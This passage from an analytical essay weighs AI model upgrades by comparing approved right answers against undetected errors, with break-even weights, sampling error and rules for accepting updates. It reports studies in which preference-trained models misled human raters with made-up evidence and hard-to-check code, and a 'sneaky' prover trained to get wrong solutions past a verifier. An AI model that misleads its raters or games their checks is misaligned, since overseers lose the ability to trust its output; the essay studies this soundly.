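| New model, unchecked | 700 − 300*h* | 700 | 400 | −200 | −1,100 |
| New model, checked | 640 − 165*h* | 640 | 475 | 145 | −350 |
| Old model, checked | 540 − 120*h* | 540 | 420 | 180 | −180 |
| Old model, unchecked | 600 − 400*h* | 600 | 200 | −600 | −1,800 |
| No model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking the new model's answers loses 60 right ones and stops 135 wrong ones, so the check is worthwhile once *h* exceeds 60/135, or 0.44. The old model with a check becomes the best option at *h* = 2.2, and its net benefit falls to zero at *h* = 540/120, or 4.5.

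| Error weight | Acting threshold | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.44 | Below 31% | New model, unchecked |
| 0.44 to 2.2 | 31% to 69% | New model, checked |
| 2.2 to 4.5 | 69% to 82% | Old model, checked |
| Above 4.5 | Above 82% | No model |

Someone collecting ideas for birthday presents might belong in the top row. The analyst belongs in the bottom one.

The curve has to include the option of using no model because the better of two models can still do more harm than good. At *h* = 6, the old model beats the new one by 170, but a user who relied on it would lose the equivalent of 180 right answers compared with doing the tasks another way. Someone comparing only the two models would still choose the old one. When *h* is between 3.9 and 4.5, only the old model is worth using.

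Accepting everything belongs on the curve for the same reason. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) describes two models that predict a man's risk of prostate cancer. One was better at telling high-risk men from low-risk men, but its predicted risks were somewhat off. On the decision curve, neither model did better than a biopsy for every man with a raised PSA level, a common warning sign, unless the man's threshold was above 30%. The threshold is the risk at which he would agree to a biopsy, and few men would set it that high.

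Counting the time spent on checking narrows the middle of the range of weights. For the analyst, the time needed to check 1,000 drafts offsets the value of 250 approved right answers. With that time included, the new model unchecked is best up to a weight of about 2.3, the old model checked is best from there to 2.4, and using no model is best above 2.4. The new model with a check is never best.

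### Break-even in minutes

Lijo uses the same reasoning to compare work done with an AI tool and work done without it. If the tool saves time but lets more defects through, the break-even defect cost is the price per defect at which the tool stops being worthwhile:

λ* = *τ*·*T*/*δ*

Here *T* is the average time the task takes without the tool, *τ* is the share of that time saved, and *δ* is the increase in the share of finished work that contains a defect. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, so it is worth using if dealing with each defect later takes less than 600 minutes. A tool that slows work but reduces defects is worth using only if dealing with each defect takes more than λ*.

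Lijo applies the formula to an experiment in which consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, consultants took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% got the right answer. With GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60% were right. The tool was worth using on this task only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer in less than 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes, which isn't much longer than the whole task took without AI.

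In the example with 1,000 answers, the break-even damage per undetected error, λ*, depends on how long the tasks take. With the analyst's times, each approved answer saves 40 minutes of writing, whether or not it is right. The new model's 145 additional approvals save 5,800 minutes and include 45 undetected errors, so λ* is about 129 minutes. Multiplying the break-even weight by 40 minutes gives only 89 minutes. The 40-minute difference is the writing time that an undetected error appears to save, which the later damage must exceed before the error causes a net loss.

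Lijo took the idea from health economics, where the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost of a new treatment divided by its extra health benefit. A health service compares this ratio with the most it is willing to pay for, say, an additional year of life. Because the ratio alone can mislead, economists also plot extra cost and extra benefit on a plane with four quadrants. *Economic evaluation*, a guide for readers of such studies, warns that a negative ratio may look good but could mean either that a treatment costs less and works better or that it costs more and works worse. The break-even weight is ambiguous in the same way. Gaining 50 approved right answers while removing 25 undetected errors gives −2, and so does losing 50 such answers while adding 25 such errors. Evaluators should therefore report Δ*a* and Δ*b* as well as their ratio.

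### How sampling error affects the comparison

Another 1,000 questions would give somewhat different counts. Net benefit is an average of scores of 1, −*h* and 0, so for *n* independent answers its variance is

[*a* + *h*²·*b* − (*a* − *h*·*b*)²]/*n*

If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two variances. At *h* = 9, the difference is −0.305 per answer, and its standard error is about 0.15 with 1,000 answers per model. With 250 answers per model, the standard error is about 0.31, which is as large as the difference.

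| *h* | Difference (new minus old) | Standard error, 1,000 answers | Chance that the new model is better | Standard error, 250 answers | Chance that the new model is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.055 | 0.03 | 95% | 0.07 | 80% |
| 3 | −0.035 | 0.06 | 28% | 0.12 | 39% |
| 9 | −0.305 | 0.15 | 2% | 0.31 | 16% |

The chances assume that nothing else is known about the models and that the example's figures are the ones a study observed.

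A heavy weight magnifies chance variation in the number of undetected errors. When *h* is large, doubling it nearly doubles the standard error, and a study then needs about four times as many answers to bring the standard error back down. The problem is worst when undetected errors are rare. Suppose an old model has 900 approved right answers and two undetected errors per 1,000, while a new one has 950 and three. The new model is better by 0.049 at *h* = 1 and worse by 0.049 at *h* = 99. For that difference to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual criterion for statistical significance, a study needs about 240 answers per model at *h* = 1 and about 80,000 at *h* = 99, because at the higher weight the result depends almost entirely on a few undetected errors.

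The break-even weight is even harder to estimate because it is a ratio, with the increase in undetected errors as its denominator. In the example, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 8.6 with 1,000 independent answers per model. With 250, the interval starts at 0.2 and has no upper limit, because the increase in undetected errors could be anywhere from −16 to 106 per 1,000. The ratio grows without bound as the denominator approaches zero and is negative when the denominator is negative.

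*Affecting patients with work-related problems by educational training of their GPs* reports a trial with a cost-effectiveness ratio of −€87,214, but when the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, the estimates fell almost equally into all four quadrants of the cost-effectiveness plane. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* (Liu and Chen, 2026) notes that such problems have led economists to prefer the incremental net benefit, which fixes a price for the health gain and subtracts the extra cost. For assistants, this means choosing a few values of *h* and reporting the difference in net benefit at each one with its confidence interval.

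A study can reduce the error by giving both models the same questions, as in the example, and analysing the difference between their scores on each question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that this helps whenever the models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. If their scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance halves under Miller's formula, although the paper's worked example gives a reduction of a third. Suppose that both models make an undetected error on 100 of the questions in the example. Those errors cancel out, leaving 20 that only the old model makes and 65 that only the new one makes. The standard error of the increase in undetected errors then falls from 15.6 to 9.1 per 1,000.

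Related questions have the opposite effect. If several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may get them all wrong, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Allowing for this tripled the standard error in one of Miller's examples. Answers judged by the same rater are related too. When Lijo simulated a study in which 16 workers each did 15 tasks, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value 88% of the time instead of 95%.

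### Choosing before the evidence is conclusive

Vickers and colleagues argue against the kind of rule that would keep an old model until a new one shows a statistically significant improvement. In their example, a statistician has to catch a train and can take one of two buses. Past journeys suggest a 70% chance of arriving on time with one and 67% with the other, and the difference isn't significant. The statistician should still take the bus with the 70% chance, since waiting for more data would mean missing the train.

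They also show how much evidence it could take to meet the requirement. In a hypothetical study of 600 men, using a prediction model at a threshold of 10% would spare a net nine in 100 men an unnecessary biopsy. Proving that the model was better than giving every man a biopsy would take a sample four or five times as large. At a threshold of 5%, even 250,000 men would probably not be enough.

Users are worse off if a developer keeps the old model when the new one is better. In the example, the old model has the better estimate at *h* = 3, but there is a 28% chance that the new one is better. Vickers and colleagues would choose the model with the better estimate and treat the uncertainty as a reason to consider further research. More research is worthwhile if choosing the wrong model would have serious consequences and the additional data could change the decision. A developer can often run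 a larger test before release.

### Three rules for accepting a new model

A developer could choose the model with the greatest net benefit, set a fixed limit on the increase in undetected errors, or accept a new model only if no outcome gets worse. The table applies all three rules to some possible changes per 1,000 answers, with a limit of 20 additional undetected errors.

| Approved right answers | Undetected errors | Net benefit at *h* = 3 | Ceiling of +20 | No outcome worse |
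|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | +45 | Reject (−35) | Reject | Reject |
| +200 | +45 | Accept (+65) | Reject | Reject |
| +100 | +1 | Accept (+97) | Accept | Reject |
| +30 | +15 | Reject (−15) | Accept | Reject |

Net benefit works best when the same people receive the gains and suffer the harm, and when they roughly agree on *h*. Because it accounts for the size of both changes, a small increase in errors can be acceptable for a large gain but not for a small one. The main objection is that enough small gains can justify any amount of harm to someone else. For example, a model that sends more tenants wrong notices will still have a higher net benefit if it saves letting agents enough time.

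A ceiling protects those tenants even if people disagree about *h*. Medical researchers call the permitted deterioration a non-inferiority margin. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) consider an update acceptable if no measure of performance falls by more than its margin and at least one improves. *Managing the risks of making the wrong diagnosis* similarly proposes limits on a test's errors, which can be stricter for one kind of error than for the other, depending on the consequences.

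The main objection to a ceiling is that it ignores the size of the gain. In the table, it excludes a model that adds 200 approved right answers but allows one that adds only 30. Applying a ceiling also requires a lot of data. If both models have 120 undetected errors per 1,000 answers, a study needs about 2,000 independent answers from each to rule out an increase of more than 20 per 1,000.

The ceiling should apply to *b*, because a ceiling on the false-approval rate could block a model that does nothing but correct errors.

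A limit on the errors each update may add can also fail when updates are repeated. If each of five updates adds 20 undetected errors per 1,000, the total rises from 120 to 220 without any update exceeding the limit. Feng and colleagues call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials. They simulated updates to a diagnostic model with a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between them, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version consistently ended with a model worse than the original on both measures.

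Comparing updates only with the original version prevents that decline but can discard later improvements. In another simulation, where proposed updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better, this policy approved almost anything, and performance swung widely. The policies that worked compared each candidate with every version approved so far and limited the errors that build up over repeated tests. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that earlier safeguards of this kind assume the data don't change over time. That assumption doesn't hold for an assistant, because the questions people ask it change.

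A rule that a new model must not worsen any outcome needs no weight. A model that passes is at least as good as the old one for every user with a positive *h*, so the analyst and the person looking for birthday presents can both accept it. The rule must cover only approved right answers and undetected errors. If it covered all four cells of the two-by-two table, which add up to one, a model that corrected a detected error would fail for having fewer detected errors.

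The main objection to the rule is that it rejects very good trades. One extra undetected error can block a model that gives 100 extra approved right answers, even though only users with a weight above 100 would be worse off. Feng and colleagues consider a margin of zero too strict in some situations. The rule also favours whichever model came first. In the example, the new model cannot replace the old one because it has more undetected errors. If the new model had been released first, the old one could not have replaced it, because the old one has fewer approved right answers.

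### Rare catastrophes and repeated errors

Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains an undetected error with a weight of 5,000, such as advice that leads to a death. On average, this lowers net benefit by 500 per 1,000 answers, which is more than the new model's net benefit at *h* = 1. But a random sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no such error, in which case the calculation would omit this loss.

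A developer could set a separate limit on the rate of catastrophic errors and use net benefit for the rest. This avoids having to say how many correct recipes are worth one death, but the developer still has to show that the model stays below the limit. Under a rule Lijo uses to decide when checks are unnecessary, *k* audited answers without a failure support 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*k*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 audited answers without a catastrophic error. AI judges could make such an audit affordable, though they also make mistakes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites recent work on how to allow for those mistakes when certifying that a failure rate is below a set limit.

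A ceiling of zero on the catastrophic error rate would rule out every assistant and most human advisers. Whether a rate is acceptable depends partly on how often people make the same error without the assistant.

A single mistake can also reach many users. If 5% of an assistant's users ask the same question, an undetected error in the answer adds 50 undetected errors per 1,000 answers, though it counts as only one in a test set. Suppose the old model answers that question correctly with raters' approval, and the new model makes an undetected error. At *h* = 1, the new model loses 100 per 1,000 answers on this question. If the other 95% of use resembles the example, the new model gains only about 52 there, so the old model is better overall. Evaluators should therefore weight each question by how often people ask it.

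Even with those weights, net benefit assumes that 1,000 copies of an error do 1,000 times as much harm as one. If an assistant wrongly tells one household that its tap water is unsafe, the family buys a few bottles. If it tells a whole city the same thing, the shops run out, and people who really need bottled water can't get it. So the error weight for that answer depends on how many people receive it.

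## What published comparisons of models show under different weights

An evaluator can also calculate break-even weights for models that researchers have tested on real raters, using the changes in accuracy, approval and rater error from one model to the next. Wen and colleagues report enough to estimate these changes for three pairs of models. In all three, the new model comes out worse at almost any positive weight.

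### Three models trained for approval

In each pair, the old model was trained on example answers, and the new model was the same model after preference training. The reading models were based on Llama-2-7B and the programming models on DeepSeek-Coder-7B, both small compared with commercial assistants.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model. One used a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question. The other used a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two models a question and choose the better answer.

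The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, raters had checked programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each. Passing the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between one rater and another (0.63). Passing the full test suite had a correlation of only 0.49 with raters' verdicts.

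The raters were reasonably well qualified. For the reading questions, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own inputs. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading questions and 20 for the programs, but dropped those who blindly agreed with the model, were careless or cheated during a practice round. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, up to $9 for a program.

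Raters judged 250 questions from each dataset, with these results.

| | Approval rate | Rater error rate | False-approval rate on shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters don't seem to have become lazier. They used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the new model's programs (558 seconds on average) than on the old one's (540). The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result. All three increases were statistically significant, although the programming result, with only ten raters, barely was (p = 0.049).

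The raters' comments suggest why they missed more errors. In the reading task, both models' arguments included made-up evidence. The old model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The new model's arguments were consistent, and its made-up evidence, which included statistics, was more plausible. In the programming task, the new model's code was tangled and hard to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which the code often passed.

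One such program passed every test that raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The old model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but raters could see the fault in a short, separate function. The program whose errors raters missed was therefore the worse of the two, which a count of undetected errors doesn't reflect.

Raters were also more confident when they missed errors in the new reading models' answers, and more often reported being 100% sure. In programming, raters made most of the additional mistaken approvals with 75% confidence, so a programmer who acted only when completely sure would probably have avoided most of them. Wen and colleagues warn against reading these ratings as true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged raters from saying they were unsure.

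### The change in undetected errors

Wen and colleagues included about as many shared errors as shared right answers, so each false-approval rate rests on about 100 questions. The difference between two such rates has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points, and all three increases are larger than that. These rates cover only shared errors, so the number of undetected errors has to be calculated from approval and rater error.

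Wen and colleagues found that accuracy barely rose, so this first calculation treats it as unchanged. The change in undetected errors is then half the sum of the changes in approval and rater error, and the change in approved right answers is half the change in approval minus half the change in rater error. Wen and colleagues published only the first two columns below, and the others are calculated from those. All columns are in percentage points.

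| | Approval | Rater error | Approved right answers | Undetected errors | Net benefit, *h* = 1 | Net benefit, *h* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | +15.6 | −4.8 | +10.8 | −15.6 | −37.2 |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | +7.4 | +1.0 | +8.4 | −7.4 | −24.2 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | −0.05 | +14.35 | −14.4 | −43.1 |

In programming, raters accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and no more right ones. With the task-specific reward, they accepted almost 11 more wrong answers and about five fewer right ones, so approval rose six points. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen an improvement in all three cases.

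Only the general reward has a break-even weight, Δ*a*/Δ*b* = 1.0/8.4, or about 0.12. The corresponding acting threshold is 11%, so the new model is better only for someone willing to act on an answer that is about 89% likely to be wrong.

These results depend on the assumption about accuracy. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, put the accuracy of the general-reward model at about 52% before training and 50% after. If accuracy falls by two points, undetected errors rise by 9.4 points and approved right answers don't change, so the old model is better at every positive weight. Multiplying the false-approval rates by the models' error rates of 48% and 50% would instead give a 12.7-point rise in undetected errors.

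In general, each extra point of accuracy adds half a point to approved right answers and takes half a point off undetected errors. The table shows the break-even weight for several possible changes in accuracy. A dash means the old model is better at every positive weight.

| Change in accuracy | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 points | – | – | – |
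| No change | – | 0.12 | – |
| +2 points | – | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| +5 points | – | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Even a five-point gain in accuracy would leave every break-even weight below 1. At a weight of 1, net benefit is *a* − *b*, which equals *A* − *E*, so the new model is better only if accuracy rises by more than rater error. That would have required accuracy gains of 15.6, 7.4 and 14.4 points.

The same formula roughly shows whether the models were worth using at all. With the general reward, net benefit at *h* = 1 falls from about 11 right answers per 100 (52 − 40.8) to about 2 (50 − 48.2). For programming, Chandna and colleagues measured the old model's accuracy at about 35%, which they considered similar to the original figure. Its net benefit is then about 4 per 100. If accuracy stayed at 35%, the new model's net benefit is about −11 per 100, and a programmer would do better to ignore it.

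Net benefit is less suitable for the reading questions because they had only two answers. Someone who rejects one answer can choose the other, so a detected error is as useful as an approved right answer. The better measure is how often the rater's verdict is correct, which fell from 57.1% to 41.5% with the task-specific reward and from 59.2% to 51.8% with the general one. Random guessing would give 50%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the raters because unsure verdicts counted as rejections, but it also favours the old models.

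### The dispute over the training

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. They doubt that this experiment shows how often that happens in ordinary RLHF, because they found that the reading models had hardly seen the texts they were questioned on.

The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but during preference training the code cut each one off after 482. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 89% of those in the training set and 86% of those in the validation set lacked enough information to determine the correct answer. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without any of the passage, so they could not directly check whether the argument was true.

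A model trained this way can raise its score by arguing better but has little opportunity to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the general reward, their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. A rater who sees one answer at a time would have difficulty noticing this pattern.

They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and instructed the model to reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy now rose substantially, though they report the rise as 49% to 72% in one place and 36% to 70% in another. When they kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve. But even with the shortened texts, accuracy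 no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original fall must have depended partly on the older model or its instructions.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how many undetected errors the corrected model would produce. But if accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, wrong answers fall from 51% to 28%, so undetected errors can increase only if the share of all wrong answers that raters approve becomes at least 1.8 times as high. For example, if raters missed 47% of wrong answers before training, they would have to miss more than 85% afterwards. That is possible, but it would be a larger increase than any Wen and colleagues measured.

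The programming result is less affected. The training code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this model, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the more reliable of the two, although it rests on ten raters and a reward the researchers designed themselves.

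In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say that they designed the reward models to be flawed. They wanted to imitate raters who lack the time to check a long text, and they did not tell or train the models to deceive anyone. They add that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

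Part of this reply is convincing, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes and real raters do judge partly on how plausible an argument sounds. But the raters in the study, unlike the reward models, could search the passage for a quotation. Chandna and colleagues also point out that in the earlier experiments that inspired this design, judges without the full text had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The reward model's lack of information also doesn't explain why the model being trained should be given so little of the passage.

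The dispute doesn't change any rater's verdict. People did approve more wrong answers from these new models, and the old ones were better for nearly everyone. But the break-even weights for reading are close to zero largely because the new models had so little chance to become more accurate. We can infer little from them about preference training that improves both accuracy and persuasiveness, as in the example with 1,000 answers.

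### Training for correct answers

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on the gold labels raised accuracy. Raters judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions, and the false-approval rate rose much less than it had after training on approval. In programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. Because there were fewer wrong answers and raters missed only a slightly larger share of them, the number of undetected errors may well have fallen. These results support the view that the flawed reward, rather than further training in general, made the other models more misleading.

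Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever its final answer was right. The model became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, especially on problems that the model could not solve reliably. According to OpenAI's *Prover verifier games improve legibility*, they made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

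Accuracy and rater error both rose, so which model is better depends on which kind of error the raters made. A rater with 45 seconds to check a page of confusing algebra might reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. The table uses invented numbers to show the difference. In both versions of the model trained only for correctness, accuracy rises from 70% to 85% and rater error from 10% to 19%.

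| Per 1,000 answers | Starting model | Trained for correctness, right answers hard to follow | Trained for correctness, errors hard to spot | Trained to be checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved right answers | 650 | 710 | 770 | 730 |
| Wrongly rejected answers | 50 | 140 | 80 | 50 |
| Undetected errors | 50 | 50 | 110 | 50 |
| Detected errors | 250 | 100 | 40 | 170 |

If the additional rater errors are all wrong rejections, the model trained for correctness is better than the starting model at every positive weight. The wrong rejections make it less useful than it could be, but they add no undetected errors. If many of the additional rater errors are undetected errors, the trained model gains 120 approved right answers and 60 undetected errors, so the starting model is better for users with a weight above 2. The two cases have the same net benefit at *h* = 1 but differ at higher weights,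 and accuracy and rater error alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

The last column represents the remedy that Kirchner and colleagues propose. They trained a verifier, a model much smaller than the "prover" that writes the solutions, to judge whether solutions were correct. The prover then played two roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier judged correct, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier judged correct. The researchers then retrained the verifier on solutions from both roles and repeated the process. They aimed to produce a verifier that is hard to fool and a helpful prover whose solutions are easy to check.

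After several rounds, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and raters judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

Whether a checkable model is worth its lower accuracy depends on *h*. In the invented example, the checkable model has 40 fewer approved right answers than the model whose errors are hard to spot, but also 60 fewer undetected errors. The break-even weight is 40/60, or 0.67, so most users should prefer the less accurate model. If the other model's main fault is instead that its right answers are hard to follow, the checkable model is better at every positive weight.

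The experiment used one set of fairly easy problems, and the method was sensitive to the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. As an unwelcome side effect, raters found the sneaky prover's wrong solutions harder to recognise with each round, although Kirchner and colleagues note that this comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

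The tax may also be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that one model could solve the problem in whatever way works best and a second could then write a clear explanation. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) develops this idea by keeping the solver fixed and training a "translator" to put its solution into a checkable form without changing the answer. If the translator always keeps the answer, accuracy stays the same, and the weighted comparison from diagnostic testing applies without the correction that two models normally need. An evaluator would only need to check whether people approve more right answers and fewer wrong ones after the translation.

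### When models stop declining questions

Earlier generations of models also changed in a way that accuracy doesn't show. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. They sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, counting refusals and replies that didn't answer the question as avoidant.

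Larger models and those trained to follow instructions gave more right answers and avoided far fewer questions, with GPT-4 avoiding almost none. But plausible wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance, so the share of incorrect answers rose markedly from the early models to the later ones. The early models were not especially cautious, since much of their avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, but a user could easily have rejected it.

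Declining a question adds zero to a model's net benefit, while answering it can add 1 or subtract *h*. Suppose a model starts answering 100 questions it used to decline. It gets 40 right, and users approve 36 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. The change is worthwhile only if *h* is below the break-even weight of 36/30, or 1.2. Counting the time users spend checking answers lowers that weight. For the analyst with the company accounts, declining was worth 0.25 per question because she had nothing to check. If the same value applies to all 100 questions, the break-even weight falls to (36 − 25)/30, or about 0.37.

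Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts recruited online, to label models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. Participants often accepted wrong answers. The models' errors and the participants' oversights were both rare enough for safe use only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are easy to check by comparing the letters. The models made more mistakes on harder questions, but participants did not reject more answers to compensate, even though they could tell the questions were hard.

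GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, where people often miss errors. Correcting those errors would reduce the number that go undetected, but answering questions that earlier models avoided would increase it. The study of human checking compares easy questions with hard ones, not old models with new ones, so it doesn't show which effect was larger.

The models in the study are now several generations old, and Zhou and colleagues excluded those that used external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, so the results are a poor guide to how often current assistants are wrong. An evaluator can still use the study's three categories to see whether a new model gained right answers by correcting errors or by attempting more questions.

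## How users' checking changes the number of undetected errors

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study had a time limit and earned more for correct verdicts. People who use an assistant in everyday life decide for themselves how long to spend checking. They may spend half an hour on one answer and not check the next at all, and they will probably check less once they believe the assistant is usually right. The false-approval rate among paid, timed raters may therefore differ from the rate in everyday use.

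In the example with 1,000 answers, the new model gives 300 wrong answers, and raters approve 165 of them. The table compares the new model with the old one (540 approved right answers and 120 undetected errors) under three assumptions about how users check the new model's answers. It doesn't include the time users spend checking.

| How users check the new model | Approved right answers | Undetected errors | Break-even weight |
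|---|---|---|---|
| As the raters did | 640 | 165 | 2.2 |
| Thoroughly enough to keep undetected errors at the old level | 640 | 120 | None (new model always better) |
| Not at all | 700 | 300 | 0.89 |

How much users check the new model's answers determines whether it is better for everyone or only for people who hardly mind an undetected error. A study with a fixed time limit can't measure how much they check.

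### How long it pays to check

Lijo treats checking as a search. A draft contains a defect with probability *q*, and the user checks it for *V* minutes. If there is a defect, the chance of finding it in that time is

1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is there. With κ = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of defects, ten minutes finds 86% and 20 minutes finds 98%.

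A defect that the user finds takes *R* minutes to repair, and one that gets through costs *c* minutes later, so finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. The chance of finding a defect in the next minute is about *q*·exp(−*V*/κ)/κ, so the user should stop when

*q*·exp(−*V*/κ) = κ/(*c* − *R*)

The left-hand side is the probability that the draft still contains a defect after the check. The right-hand side, which Lijo calls *q*†, doesn't depend on how often the assistant is wrong. Solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

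*V* = κ·ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

If *q* is below *q*†, checking isn't worthwhile at all. Lijo's example has κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 minutes, so *q*† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. A detected error takes 10 minutes more than a correct draft, and an undetected error takes 590 minutes more than a detected one, which corresponds to an error weight *h* of 59.

| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Drafts with an undetected error | False-approval rate |
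|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19.3 minutes | 0.85% | 2% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 3% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% | 100% |

If an upgrade reduces the share of defective drafts from 40% to 10%, users save about seven minutes of checking and three minutes of repairs per draft. But they miss just as many errors, because they check less when there is less to find. A better assistant reduces undetected errors only once its error rate falls below *q*†.

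If raters in a study spent ten minutes on every draft, they would miss about 14% of defects from either version, so we would expect undetected errors to fall from 5.4% of drafts to 1.4%. But when users choose their own checking time, the false-approval rate quadruples from 2% to 8%, although no defect has become harder to spot.

Making the check easier reduces undetected errors. If linking each figure to its source halved κ to 2.5 minutes, *q*† would also halve, to 0.42%.

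### What the result assumes

The calculation assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that repairs introduce no new ones and that users raise no false alarms. It also assumes that users know the assistant's true error rate and decide in advance how long to check.

Lijo relaxed some of these assumptions. If users stop at the first defect they find, the share of drafts with an undetected error rises slightly as the assistant improves, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are defective to 0.77% when 10% are and 0.84% when 2% are. The share also changes with the assistant's error rate if the chance of finding a defect follows a different curve. Nobody has tested on people whether undetected errors stay constant, so the result is best read as a reason not to assume that they will fall as the assistant improves.

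Users must also care about all the later damage, including damage to other people. The analyst with the company accounts lost only 60 of the 600 minutes that an undetected error wasted. If she counts only her own time, *q*† is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. She will let an error through in 10% of drafts instead of 0.85%, and she will stop checking altogether once the assistant's error rate falls to 10%.

A better AI can make the finished work worse. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The employer loses more from a failure than the worker does. Using values from the paper's illustration, suppose that a worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, that working by hand takes 1 unit of effort, and that a failure leaves her 14 units worse off than a success.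 Suppose also that she is so bad at spotting the AI's errors that checking is pointless.

If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she would lose 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units on average by using it and save only 1, so she works by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, she would lose only 0.7 units, so she hands the task over. The share of successful work then falls from 75% to 70%. A failure is 26 units worse than a success for the employer, who therefore loses 1.3 units from the change and saves at most 0.3. The AI's improvement leaves the employer worse off even though nobody has misjudged the AI.

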